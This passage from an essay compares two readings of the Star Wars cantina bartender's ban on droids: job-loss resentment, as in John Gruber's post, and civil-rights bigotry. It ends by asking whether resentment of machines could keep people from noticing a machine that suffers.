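Potenza's restaurant resembles the cantina on Tatooine, where the bartender shouts that he doesn't serve "their kind". Gizmodo took that line as proof that Star Wars has always treated synthetic beings as second-class, and so found it fitting that the franchise had supplied the insult. In April 2026, John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, considered the bartender's point of view. As a child he couldn't see why anyone would ban something as much fun as a robot, but he could tell from the bartender's tone that he wasn't apologizing for a rule. As an adult he wrote that "the underclass deeply resented droids." He ended, "I think about this scene more and more lately." The post doesn't mention AI, but that is probably what he had in mind.

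In the civil rights reading, which Cyrus Patell has set out most fully, the droids are the victims and the bartender is a bigot. In Gruber's reading, the bartender speaks for people who have lost something to machines or fear they will. The scene allows both readings because the bartender never explains why he says "We don't want them here", which could express contempt for droids or anger about them.

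The script that Daring Fireball quotes offers some support for Gruber's reading, since several customers along the bar also glare at Luke. So does Wallace's guidebook, which describes an anti-droid movement fueled partly by lost jobs. The film offers less support. Nobody in the cantina complains about work, and at least some of the customers are smugglers and pirates, who have no obvious reason to fear for their jobs. Luke is the one worker droids might replace, and he is eager to leave the farm. The words "their kind" and Lucas's own explanation of the ban also fit prejudice better than a labor dispute.

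The two readings are compatible. Free laborers have sometimes resented slaves for undercutting their wages, and they could be right about the wages even though the slaves were blameless. If the cantina's customers have lost work to droids, they should blame people like Owen, who buys droids to work his farm. But the bartender sends out the two droids and lets Luke, who owns them, stay for a drink. The couple in the TikTok video likewise shout at a delivery robot, which didn't decide to replace anyone.

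Gruber's reading applies to real machines as long as people resent them, and many people do, whether or not any machine has a mind. The civil rights reading applies only if a machine can be wronged, and the people who rated AI systems below an ant evidently doubted that any could be. If such a machine does exist, or is built later, resentment will make that harder to notice, because people who believe a machine has taken their work have little reason to look for signs that it suffers.
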